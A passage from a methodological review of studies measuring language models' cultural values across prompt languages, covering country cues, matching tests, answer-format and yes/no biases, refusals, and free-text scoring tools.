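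These country cues were always in the local language, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have worked better in English. The target also changes when the prompt names a country, for example from everyone interviewed in Spanish to only Mexicans. Subtracting the first column of the table from the others therefore gives only a rough estimate of the cue's effect.

### Local languages versus personas

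Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that naming a culture in the prompt improves the match more than prompting in its language, and that naming it in its own language works no better than naming it in English. Liu and colleagues conclude that matching the questionnaire's language steers models more effectively than existing methods. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 144 World Values Survey questions in eight languages, covering ten countries.

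The two existing methods were giving the model a persona from the country and few-shot prompting, which adds five examples of how the country's people actually answered other questions. Liu and colleagues ran each method, and a prompt with neither, in English and in the local language. They used the same Wasserstein score as Santurkar and colleagues, on which 1 is a perfect match.

The next table compares their averages for China and Germany with the results of the other two studies. Higher numbers are better in every row. The gains are relative to an English prompt with no country cue.

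| | Language only | Country cue in English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: gain in score, China | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| Liu and colleagues: gain in score, Germany | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| Luther and Brown: reduction in distance from China | 15% | 30% | 22% |
| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté: gain in profile correlation, average of ten countries | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté: correlation across countries, WVS questions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
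| Rigouts Terryn and Bulté: correlation across countries, VSM dimensions | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

Liu and colleagues' averages for language alone and for a persona are practically the same in these two countries, so they do not show that language alone works better. Few-shot prompting in English did better than language alone for China (0.860 against 0.837) and slightly worse for Germany (0.858 against 0.861). Their stronger finding is that switching to the local language improved results in over 82% of 240 combinations of method, model and country.

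Much of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when they use the same baseline. In both, the local language usually improves on English when the prompt has no country cue. They differ mainly on whether it still helps when the prompt names the country. Even with a country cue, they agree on China, where adding Chinese raised Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's profile correlation from 0.43 to 0.53. For Germany, adding German lowered their correlation from 0.85 to 0.80, whereas Liu and colleagues found an improvement.

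The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a version of DeepSeek-V3. With Liu and colleagues' persona prompts, Chinese and German improved the scores of all three. In Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, the same models matched the differences between countries less well on the WVS questions when the cue was in the local language. But Liu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't apply equally to every model they tested. GPT-5, the strongest, gained almost nothing from adding the local language to a persona, going from 0.895 to 0.898 for China and staying at 0.913 for Germany, which is close to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's result.

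The measures probably explain more of the difference in results. Liu and colleagues compared whole distributions, so their score improves if changing the prompt language shifts all the answers up or down the scale toward a country's answers, or makes their spread more realistic. Neither change affects a correlation between average answers.

The correlations across countries measure whether a model's answers are high and low for the same countries as in the survey. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté calculated them for each question, using the model's answers for 11 countries. Prompts in one language can bring answers closer to a country's survey answers without improving the correlation, if prompts in other languages bring them closer to that country too. Liu and colleagues' main comparison holds the country fixed and varies the prompt, so it cannot detect this.

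### Whether the matching language stands out

The matching test checks whether a prompt in Turkish brings a model's answers closer to Turkey's than to those of unrelated countries, and whether it does so more than prompts in other languages do. This requires a table with a column for each language and a row for each country. If matching matters, each cell that pairs a language with its own country should show a closer match than the other cells in its row and column.

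The table shows Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's profile correlations for prompts in seven of their 11 languages, without a country cue. The matching pairs are in bold.

| Respondents | Arabic | Hindi | Farsi | Turkish | German | Dutch | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | **0.26** | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| India | 0.28 | **0.25** | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
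| Iran | 0.36 | 0.37 | **0.30** | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Turkey | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | **0.28** | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Germany | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.76** | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Netherlands | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | **0.84** | 0.81 |
| United States | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.81 | **0.82** |

The Turkish column shows the pull that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté describe. The models' answers in Turkish correlated at 0.28 with those of Turks, but at 0.60 or more with those of the Dutch, Germans and Americans. Averaged over all 11 languages, the correlations were between 0.68 and 0.75 for Germany, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and no higher than 0.35 for any other country. Models made in China showed the same pattern as those made in the United States.

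Across the full table, the matching language gave the highest correlation in its row only for Egypt, the Netherlands and the United States. The matching country came first in its column only for Dutch and English. But it is too strict to require a win in both directions, because a country far from the models' default can never come first in its column, however much its language helps. A fairer test removes what is typical of the language and what is typical of the country. If S(l, c) is the correlation between answers in language l and respondents in country c, the remainder is

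M(l, c) = S(l, c) − mean for language l − mean for country c + mean of the whole table.

Statisticians call this an interaction. For Turkish and Turkey it is 0.28 − 0.42 − 0.17 + 0.40 = 0.09, so the correlation is 0.09 higher than the general effects of the language and the country would predict. For Turkish and India it is 0.08, so the effect of prompting in Turkish is hardly more specific to Turks than to Indians.

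The remainders for the 11 matching pairs average 0.07, and all but those for Brazil and Russia are positive. If languages and countries were paired at random, the average would be zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The table therefore contains a small matching effect.

Most of this effect comes from a difference between two groups of countries rather than between individual countries. Prompts in Arabic, Hindi, Farsi and Turkish all brought the answers closer to those of Egyptians, Indians, Iranians and Turks than prompts in German, Dutch or English did. But within this group of four, the matching pairs have an average correlation of 0.27, the same as all 16 pairs, so matching the language to the country made no difference on average. The models may have learned values that these countries share, or they may simply give less liberal answers in languages that were rarer in their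 training text.

Country cues in English were not much more precise. Asking for the perspective of an Arab person raised the correlation with Egyptians to 0.48, but the correlations with Indians (0.57), Turks (0.62) and Iranians (0.67) were higher. Asking for a Turkish person's perspective gave a correlation of only 0.32 with Turks. Egypt's figures are less comparable because interviewers there did not ask four of the 23 questions, including those on homosexuality and sex before marriage.

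A matching test therefore needs neighbouring countries as well as distant ones. A study that compared only Turkish and English with Turkey and the United States would have found a clear match between language and country, because prompting in Turkish raised the correlation with Turks by 0.20 and lowered the correlation with Americans by 0.13.

Even such a small test can fail. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues asked ten models to answer the VSM as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. The American models came closer to the United States when prompted in English and closer to China when prompted in Chinese, but the Chinese models showed the opposite trend.

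### Random answers and the average country

A high score means little unless we know what an uninformed answer would score. Liu and colleagues' English prompts scored 0.81 on average for China, while uniform answers would score 0.83 on the four-option question used earlier to compare distance measures. The uniform-answer score for Liu and colleagues' own questions would be different, but until we know it, a language effect of 0.02 is hard to interpret.

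Random answers affect Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's correlations less. Suppose a model answers a third of the questions at random in Turkish and otherwise answers as it does in English. Its average answer to every question then moves a third of the way toward the middle of the scale, which leaves the correlation with Turks' answers the same, apart from sampling error. Random answers of this kind therefore can't explain the rise from 0.08 to 0.28, although a preference for certain positions or numbers could still affect it.

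Another uninformed answer is the average of all countries' scores, which will be close to the scores of any country near that average. Sukiennik and colleagues found that India matched the models best by raw distance, but only because its scores are near the global average. They therefore divide each country's distance from the global average by the models' distance from that country. A ratio above 1 means that the models were closer to the country than the global average was.

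Only five of the 20 countries had a ratio above 1. The United States had by far the highest at 1.99, followed by Germany (1.13), Japan (1.03), and India and Spain (1.02 each). China's ratio was 0.87, Turkey's was 0.66 and Bangladesh's was 0.59. For 15 countries, then, giving the same average scores every time would have been more accurate than the models, even though every prompt named the country.

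The ratio corrects for the global average but not for the model's own default. A model that always answered like an American would get a perfect score for the United States without adapting. The ratio also favours countries far from the global average. If the models miss two countries by 10 points each, the ratio is 2 for a country 20 points from the average and 0.5 for one 5 points away.

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with English prompts, using the average human answer distribution instead of average scores. DeepSeek-R1's answers matched Chile's almost as well as those of the United States, scoring 0.895 for Chile and 0.897 for the United States. But the average human distribution was even closer to Chile's answers than DeepSeek-R1's was, and about as close as DeepSeek-R1's to those of the United States. The average was also closer than the model for most other countries,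 so their high scores are not evidence that the model had learned their particular opinions.

### How far apart the populations are

The differences between human populations limit what a matching test can find. Germans, the Dutch and Americans gave similar answers to Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's questions, and the Japanese were fairly close to them, which partly explains why Japan is in the favoured group. Egyptians, Iranians and Turks formed a second, looser group, so a perfect imitation of Turks would also have correlated fairly well with Iranians. The diagonal barely stands out within that group, perhaps partly because these populations differ less from each other. A study can check how clear the diagonal would be for a perfect model by calculating the same table with human answers in place of the model's.

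Differences between human populations also help show whether a language effect is large. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured the variation in average answers with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. On the WVS questions, it was 0.21 for people across countries and 0.16 for models prompted in different languages. By this measure, changing the prompt language produced about three quarters as much variation as there is between human populations.

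But the two kinds of variation appear on different questions. On whether homosexuality can be justified, the figure was 0.59 for people and 0.10 for the models, which were permissive in nearly every language. On whether it is important to know about science in daily life, it was 0.22 for people and 0.42 for the models. The models' answers to the science question also tended to be slightly higher in the languages of countries where people's answers were lower (correlation −0.10).

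### People who answer in a second language

A shift in a model's answers between languages would look less strange if people's answers shifted too. Anne-Wil Harzing, a researcher in international management, tested this in *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?* (2005). She gave 3,419 students in 24 countries questionnaires about cultural values and other topics, either in English or in their native language. Answers differed considerably less between countries when the questionnaires were in English.

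Here, language compressed the differences between people's answers. This is a reason to doubt the assumption Moore, Deshpande and Yang made when they compared models with people, that a fluent bilingual would answer similarly in both languages. It also means that if a model's answers for different countries are more alike in English, this is not necessarily a defect peculiar to machines.

The students may have adopted the values they associate with English, which is known as cultural accommodation. They may also have used the rating scale differently. In *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006), a study of 26 countries, Harzing found that people chose the middle of the scale more often in English and the extremes more often in their native language. That would make countries look more alike in English even if people's values stayed the same.

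In *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality* (2019), Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits randomly assigned bilingual people in Estonia to an interview in Estonian or Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, expressed more liberal views on gender equality. Random assignment matters because people who choose their interview language may differ in other ways. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of a country's people speak as their first language, so a difference between, say, its German-speaking and French-speaking respondents in Switzerland is not an effect of the questionnaire's language.

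A model's shift can also be compared with the shifts in these experiments with bilingual people, rather than with the matching country's survey results. Turks who answer a questionnaire in English do not answer just as Americans would, and a model whose answers changed completely from American to Turkish with the language would be doing something that bilingual people have not been shown to do. To judge whether a model's shift is unusually large, researchers would need to give bilingual people the same questions in both languages and compare their shift with the model's.

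## How answer format can look like a language effect

Harzing found that people choose the middle of a rating scale more often when answering in English, so a difference in how people answer can be mistaken for a difference in values. Language models also favor some answers regardless of the question, such as the last option in a list, the letter A or the word "no". The answer format determines which of these preferences can affect a result. The format is the order and labels of the options, the scale, and whether the model answers with a symbol, a yes or no, or a sentence.

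A format preference distorts a comparison between languages only if its strength differs between them. Suppose a model endorses a statement 60% of the time in both German and Czech, but coming second in the list adds 2 points to an option in German and 12 in Czech. (These figures are invented.)

| | German | Czech | Czech minus German |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agree" comes second | 62% | 72% | +10 |
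| "Agree" comes first | 58% | 48% | −10 |
| Average of both orders | 60% | 60% | 0 |

If "agree" always came second, Czech prompts would appear to make the model more agreeable, and if it always came first, they would appear to make it less so. Averaging over both orders removes the effect. If the preference had been 12 points in both languages, the difference between the languages would have been zero in either order. But each language's figure would still have been off by 12 points, and its distance from the survey answers could have been off by the same amount.

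Running both orders also shows how much the preference itself varies. If D₁ is the difference between the languages with "agree" second, and D₂ the difference with "agree" first, then

difference in endorsement = (D₁ + D₂) / 2,

difference in position preference = (D₁ − D₂) / 2.

In the example, these are 0 and 10 points.

### How large format preferences are

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They altered the questions or options in ten ways, for example by reversing the options, adding a midpoint or introducing typing errors. They asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine models had a recency bias, a tendency to favour the last option. When the first option was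 moved to the end, eight of the models chose it between 5% and 189% more often, and Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often.

Reversing the options also moved "don't know" from the end of the list to the beginning, so some of this increase may have come from models choosing it less often. The share of "don't know" and invalid replies fell from 18.8% to 1.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 8.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. It is also unclear whether the models preferred the last position or certain numbers, because the paper's text describes renumbering the options after reversing them, but its printed example keeps each option's original number.

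Rupprecht and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's answer distribution stayed exactly the same after a change to the prompt. Reversing the options left the distribution unchanged on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and on none for Llama 3.2 1B. This test is too strict for a model whose answers vary from run to run, because even two sets of 25 replies to the same prompt would rarely match exactly.

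According to research reviewed in *GYROval* (2026), models often favour a particular letter wherever it appears, which is different from favouring a position. If each option keeps its letter when it moves, changing the order cannot cancel this preference. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to correct for both letters and positions before they could interpret their models' answers. Another approach is to drop the labels. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on 1,235 opinion questions, varying the scales, orders and labels. Instruction-tuned models answered more consistently without labels when the order was random. Instruction tuning roughly halved the variation in answers.

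Reversing a numbered scale can change an option's position, its number and the scale's direction at once. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the collection by Durmus and colleagues. One version numbered "very important" as 1 and "not at all important" as 4, and the other reversed the numbers. They also compared replies that gave only a number with those that gave the option's full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, reversing the numbers or changing the reply format often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between 15 countries' survey answers.

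That is about a third of a step on a four-point scale, which is a fairly low threshold. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114, two countries picked at random typically differ by about 0.16. Still, many of the partial shifts reported for a change of language are no larger. Williams and colleagues found an even stronger effect in the small model phi-3, whose average answers moved by about 0.20 when they reversed the scale.

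A midpoint can determine whether a model appears to have a preference. Mazeika and colleagues forced GPT-4o to choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities more than others. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pair of 11 countries. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when a five-point scale included that option. This shows how much the conclusion depends on offering the option. It doesn't prove that GPT-4o is indifferent, since the model may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer.

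Rupprecht and colleagues found that adding a midpoint to four-point scales moved the average answers of all nine models toward the centre, by 0.16 to 0.53 scale points. On ten-point scales, adding one moved some models' answers toward the centre and others' away from it. A midpoint also has to be translated, and "undecided" does not mean the same as "neither agree nor disagree". If a translation made a model more likely to choose the midpoint in one language, the model would appear to hold more moderate views in that language.

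Rupprecht and colleagues showed that format preferences are large enough to produce an apparent language effect. They did not vary the prompt language, so their results do not show whether these preferences differ between languages.

### Whether the preferences change with the language

In surveys, people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025) tested five models for this tendency in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two named answers, such as "valid" and "void", and other versions required a yes or no.

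In English, switching from the neutral version to yes/no increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. "No" was also more common for four of the five models when Braun asked whether they *disagreed*, even though "no" then expresses the opposite opinion. The models therefore seemed biased toward the word "no" rather than toward a particular opinion. German and Polish showed no consistent pattern. In German, the yes/no version increased Mistral Small's "no" answers by 220% and reduced GPT-4o's by 24%.

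Differences between tasks could explain why this preference appears to depend on language, because Braun took the questions in each language from a different dataset. The English set covered seven tasks, while the German and Polish sets each covered a single task about unfair or invalid contract clauses. Labat and colleagues avoided this problem in their multilingual experiment by asking every question in all eight languages and in every option order, but they did not compare yes/no answers with other formats.

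Huang and colleagues varied both the language and the format of questions about the same short stories. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models judged up to 105 stories (45 in Korean and French) about acts that ranged from harmless to clearly wrong. A question could be plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") or negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"), or it could list both terms ("wrong or right?") or end in "or not?". Each form also had a version with the opposite term, such as "right" in place of "wrong".

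The models answered in one of four ways:

- a free sentence
- a sentence that began with a verdict word
- a sentence that began with yes or no
- a letter that stood for a complete proposition, such as "I oppose what Elsa did"

Asking both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right separates a model's judgment from its preference for yes or no. Suppose a model says yes to "Was it wrong?" 70% of the time and no to "Was it right?" 90% of the time. Both answers mean the act was wrong, so Huang and colleagues take the average of the two rates, 80%, as the model's judgment. Half the difference, (70 − 90) / 2 = −10 points, measures the preference for yes, so a negative figure means a preference for no. This is the same calculation as for the two orders of options.

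On plain questions, models preferred "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language, by 11 points on average. Averages for individual models ranged from 5 points for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to 19 for Qwen3.8-27B. But 56% of the variation was specific to particular combinations of model and language, so subtracting one figure for each model or one for each language would not fully remove the preference. A researcher who used a single wording could mistake the remainder for a difference in values.

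With letters, the models favoured the second proposition by an average of 5 points. This preference depended more on the model than on the language, so it is less of a threat to studies that compare one model's answers across languages. The models also favoured, by 8 points, the proposition that repeated the term used in the question. For example, they were more likely to choose "I oppose" if the question asked whether they opposed an act.

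Balancing the wordings and orders did not remove the format's effect on individual scores. Within the same model and language, a story's score typically differed by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, between answers given as free sentences and answers given as letters. When the same model answered with letters in two languages, its scores also differed by 0.10 on average. Changing the format therefore affected a single story's score about as much as changing the language. The overall pattern of judgments was more stable, with a median correlation of 0.92 between free sentences and letters.

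Models were also easier to recognise across languages by their distinctive profiles when they answered with letters (39 of 48 profiles) than with free sentences (15), possibly because free sentences produced a score of exactly 0 or 1 for 81% of stories, against 49% with letters, which left fewer gradations to tell the models apart. The letter profiles were more consistent across languages for some models than for others. After Huang and colleagues subtracted what all models shared, the correlations between languages were 0.69 to 0.97 for GPT-6.1 sol and only 0.14 to 0.50 for Qwen.

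### What "yes" means after a negative question

A "yes" to "Wasn't it wrong?" can mean either "yes, it was wrong" or "yes, that's right, it wasn't wrong". Linguists usually say that the English "yes" has the first meaning and that the Japanese *hai*, after a neutral negative question, has the second. German and French have separate words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative. Usage also varies within languages, and English speakers who do not agree can answer "Do you not agree?" with either yes or no.

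To find out what the models meant, Huang and colleagues interpreted the same replies in two ways. One used a fixed rule based only on the opening word, with yes, *doch* or *si* always counted as affirming the term in the question. In the other, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged what the whole sentence asserted. The median correlation between the two sets of story scores was 0.99 after plain questions and 0.67 after negative ones. The two interpretations differed on 3.3% of individual replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones.

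The judgments themselves had hardly changed. Scores from the sentences after the yes or no correlated at 0.94 with scores from free sentences in other replies. The fixed rule had scored the opening words incorrectly.

This conclusion depends on Claude Sonnet 5 having read the sentences correctly. Native speakers agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies in Chinese, English, German and Japanese, but nobody checked the Korean and French replies. Three further checks by models using more reasoning supported its reading in 93% to 96% of the conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of the conflicts after plain questions, so the 3.3% includes errors by Claude Sonnet 5.

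The next table shows how often the opening word followed the first pattern, in which "yes" affirms the term in the question. The figures are averages over the eight models. The English examples stand for similar constructions in each language. Huang and colleagues had no Japanese equivalent of "Wasn't it wrong?".

| Question | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Korean | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
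| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 99% | 96% | 97% | 80% | 77% | 97% |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 97% | 21% | 58% | – | 41% | 91% |
| "Do you not oppose it?" | 22% | 47% | 59% | 42% | 42% | 78% |

Suppose a model always judges a certain act to be wrong. If its use of yes and no matched these averages, it would begin about 97% of its replies to "Wasn't it wrong?" with yes in English, but about 21% in Chinese. Counting yeses would show a gap of 76 percentage points, even though the model's judgment is the same in both languages.

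A separate rule for each language would not solve the problem, because even within English the same word follows opposite patterns after "Wasn't it wrong?" and "Do you not oppose it?". Models also differ within a language. When asked in Japanese whether they did not oppose an act, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen mostly used yes to mean that they opposed it, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 luna and Mistral Medium 3.5 mostly used it to mean that they did not. Most of the studies described so far do not use negative survey questions, so the 31.3% is not an estimate of their error.

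### Replies that go missing or get misread

A readout is the rule that turns a model's reply into a recorded answer. Most readouts discard refusals and uninterpretable replies, which can create a language effect if the discarded replies are not a random sample. Suppose a model accepts a statement in 60% of its replies in both English and Turkish. In English it rejects the statement in 30% and refuses to answer in 10%, while in Turkish it rejects the statement in 10% and refuses to answer in 30%. Discarding the refusals raises acceptance to 60/90 = 67% in English and 60/70 = 86% in Turkish.

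A researcher can check how much the missing replies could affect the result by counting them all as rejections and then all as acceptances. This gives an acceptance rate of 60% to 70% in English and 60% to 90% in Turkish. The ranges overlap, so the replies do not show that the model would accept the statement more often in Turkish if it always answered.

Refusal rates can change with the language, the topic and the software researchers use to access a model. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, posed 18 dilemmas with two lettered answers each. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 10.3% of its Korean replies and 5.1% of its English ones, though these figures come from different sessions. When they accessed the same model through a subscription client instead of directly, it never refused in Korean. In the interviews by Rupprecht and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B gave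 no usable answer to 91.3% of the original questions about elections, compared with 40.0% of all original questions.

Scoring rules can also misread replies that look readable. Won and colleagues found that one of their rules had recorded refusals as letter choices, which created an apparent position preference that the model did not have. Huang and colleagues found an error specific to Japanese that recorded opposition the models had not expressed. Their original rule for verdict words read 反対しません ("I do not oppose") as "oppose" because the negation comes after the word for opposition. After they changed the rule to recognise the negation, its disagreement with the sentence reading on plain Japanese questions fell from 12.5% to 1.2%.

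Some studies use the probabilities of the model's first token instead of its written answer, as Durmus and colleagues did with option letters. But according to Rupprecht and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that these probabilities do not match the written answers of instruction-tuned models. A tuned model may start with a few words of explanation, or with a refusal, before it gives any letter.

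This could affect languages unequally. Suppose the option letters together have a 95% probability of being the first token in English but only 10% in Turkish, where the model usually starts with a sentence. Researchers often rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one, which makes both languages appear to have complete answer distributions. But the Turkish distribution describes only the 10% of replies that would begin with an option letter. Reporting the letters' total probability in each language would reveal the problem. Huang and colleagues did not measure this total in their comparison, because their fixed rule used the first word of each written reply, not the probabilities behind it.

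### What the remedies leave uncorrected

Balancing the order of the options completely removes the effect of a position preference only if the preference raises endorsement in one order as much as it lowers it in the other. Suppose a model endorses a statement 90% of the time in both German and Czech when it answers based on content, but picks the second option regardless of content in a quarter of its Czech replies. Czech endorsement is then 92.5% with "agree" second and 67.5% with "agree" first. The average is 80%, which leaves a false 10-point difference from German.

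In the extreme case, a model always gives the same letter. Won and colleagues collected 40 replies to each dilemma and swapped the two answers in half of them. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 Korean replies in each order, so it chose each answer exactly 50% of the time, the same average as a truly undecided model. Through the subscription client, Opus mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, through another client, did so on all 18. An undecided model would do this on about a third of them by chance. When the models were allowed to reason before answering, each did so on four dilemmas.

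The prompt language may influence how often a model falls back on a fixed letter. With the same dilemmas and settings, Opus reasoned before 78% of its English replies but only 21% of its Korean ones. If it falls back on a fixed letter more often when it doesn't reason, it will look more neutral in Korean for a reason unrelated to its values. In a separate comparison without reasoning, its choices were less one-sided in Korean than in English. This could be because it fell back on a fixed letter less often in English, or because its opinions were firmer in English.

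Fixed letters do not explain every difference that Won and colleagues found. GPT-5.5 had no fixed-letter dilemmas in Korean, and its choice probabilities changed by an average of only 0.008 when the researchers accessed it through different software. Translating the dilemmas into English changed the probabilities by 0.22, far above the noise floor, and reversed the preferred answer on five of the 18. The translation itself could be responsible, however. For Opus, changing the software in Korean had a larger effect (0.31) than changing the language (0.20).

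Studies with balanced orders should therefore report the result for each order in each language, as well as the average. Scales with more than two options are harder to balance. Reversing a five-point scale leaves the middle option third, so it cannot cancel a preference for that position. Using every possible order would cancel it, but would also scramble a scale that people expect to run from one end to the other.

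Asking with both wordings cancels both a preference for yes or no and the influence of the term in the question. The method requires a pair of terms that are equally good opposites in every language, and the choice of pair affects the results. When Huang and colleagues changed only the pair, for instance from wrong/right to oppose/support, story scores from the same model in the same language correlated at 0.82. They therefore averaged over three or four pairs in each language. Using both wordings does not fix the scoring of negative questions. If a model uses yes to confirm the negative, the fixed rule reverses its judgment in both wordings, so the average is reversed too.

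Letters that stand for explicit propositions solve that problem, because "I oppose what Elsa did" means the same after a negative question as after a plain one. With these labels, the scores from the two kinds of question correlated at 0.95. The preferences for the second proposition and for the repeated term remain, so researchers still have to balance the orders and the wordings. The labels also push the model to choose. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, 99% of the letter replies took a side, compared with 85% of the free sentences. Some letters therefore probably record a side that the model would not have taken in its own words. If that happens more often in one language than in another, balancing will not remove the difference.

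## Free-text answers and the tools that score them

The format of a multiple-choice question can change a model's answers so much that Khan and colleagues question whether cultural alignment measured this way is a property of the model at all. Some researchers therefore let models answer in free text, which is also closer to how people use them. The model can then hedge, give reasons or decline to answer.

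Researchers have to turn free-text answers into numbers before they can compare them with survey results or with answers in another language. They use a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), translate the answers and score them with an English tool, or have another language model judge them. Any of these tools may work better in some languages than in others.

### How a scorer can create a shift

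Suppose a model accepts a statement in 60% of its replies in both English and Turkish. A classifier recognises 95% of the acceptances in English but only 70% in Turkish, and in both languages it misreads 5% of the rejections as acceptances. If p is the true acceptance rate, s the share of acceptances that the classifier recognises and f the share of rejections that it misreads, the recorded rate is

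s·p + f·(1 − p).

This gives 59% in English and 44% in Turkish, a 15-point shift that comes entirely from the classifier. If most Turks reject the statement, the model will appear to have shifted partway toward their view. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the classifier scores 95% of the English replies and 80% of the Turkish ones correctly, which averages to a respectable 87.5%. A classifier with the same error rates in both languages doesn't create a shift, but it makes a real one look smaller by multiplying it by s − f.

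Something like this may have happened in a study of brands. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 replies to questions about 20 brands in English and seven Central and Eastern European languages. A classifier scored each reply from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). In a mixed-effects analysis, which divides the variation in scores among its possible sources, language accounted for 26.5% and brand for 1.5%.

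Most of the language component depended on the English replies. Removing them cut language's share to 5.1%, while removing any other single language left it between 26.8% and 28.0%. The classifier rated 36.5% of the English replies as negative, compared with 0.7% of the replies in the other seven languages.

The models may really have been more critical in English. But the classifier was trained to recognise sentiment in tweets in eight languages, and English was the only one of them in the study, so it may have missed criticism in Czech or Latvian. It also processed only the beginning of each reply, which may have cut off different parts of the answer in different languages. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, and Żatuchin concludes that the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The same uncertainty would apply to replies about religion or abortion.

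### Whether unforced answers match people better

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) make the strongest claim for free text. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and the 24 questions in Hofstede's questionnaire. Every prompt described a married 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York, so the country cue was always present.

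Each question had four versions. Two were multiple choice, one with the original scale and one with the scale reversed. The other two presented a proposition, such as "Abortion is always justifiable", and asked for an opinion. In one, the model was told to take a clear stance, and in the other it was invited to speak freely. GPT-4o then assigned each free-text reply to a survey option.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models align better with a culture when the prompt does not force their answers. For the United States, the average soft score, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 58.6 with the original multiple-choice format and 66.8 with the freest format. The next table shows Germany's soft scores, averaged over the five models from the published results.

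| Prompt language | Multiple choice, original scale | Multiple choice, reversed scale | Free text, clear stance | Free text, unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69.2 | 70.9 | 60.4 | 72.4 |
| German | 63.4 | 70.5 | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| Change | −5.8 | −0.4 | +11.4 | +6.9 |

Switching to German appeared to move the models away from Germans' views in the original multiple-choice format but toward them in both free-text formats. Each score is based on only ten questions, but all five models scored better in German with the clear-stance prompts.

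Some of the gain from free text could come from GPT-4o's scoring. If GPT-4o places a hedged reply near the middle of a ten-point scale, the reply is at most five points from the survey answer and gets at least 44% of the maximum soft score, whereas an answer at the end of the scale can get zero. In English, unconstrained replies had a slightly higher soft score than the original multiple-choice format but matched the German survey answer exactly on fewer questions (32% against 44%). We would expect this pattern if GPT-4o put many replies near the middle. With German prompts, free text also did better on exact matches (40% against 34%), so central placement is less likely to explain the whole gain there.

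Kabir and colleagues checked GPT-4o's scoring by hand and with a second model. Two of the researchers reviewed 200 free-text replies and reported an accuracy of 95.7%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 100 replies, with a kappa of 0.81 against GPT-4o's scores. The human reviewers disagreed with GPT-4o mostly about God, homosexuality and abortion. They found it hard to put a number from 1 to 10 on hedged replies, which GPT-4o readily scored.

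The task changed along with the format. In the multiple-choice version of Hofstede's questionnaire, the model played the man from Berlin and rated how important pleasant colleagues were to him. In the free-text version, it gave its opinion on whether they were of utmost importance "for the Germans". A model may know more about Germans than it shows when it plays one, which would raise the free-text score even if the format itself didn't help.

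The Bengali results are less useful because, on the World Values Survey questions, three of the four published columns for Bengali prompts repeat the English figures for Bangladesh, shifted by one column. This error also undermines the paper's claim that the original multiple-choice format gave the best soft score in only 13% of cases in native languages.

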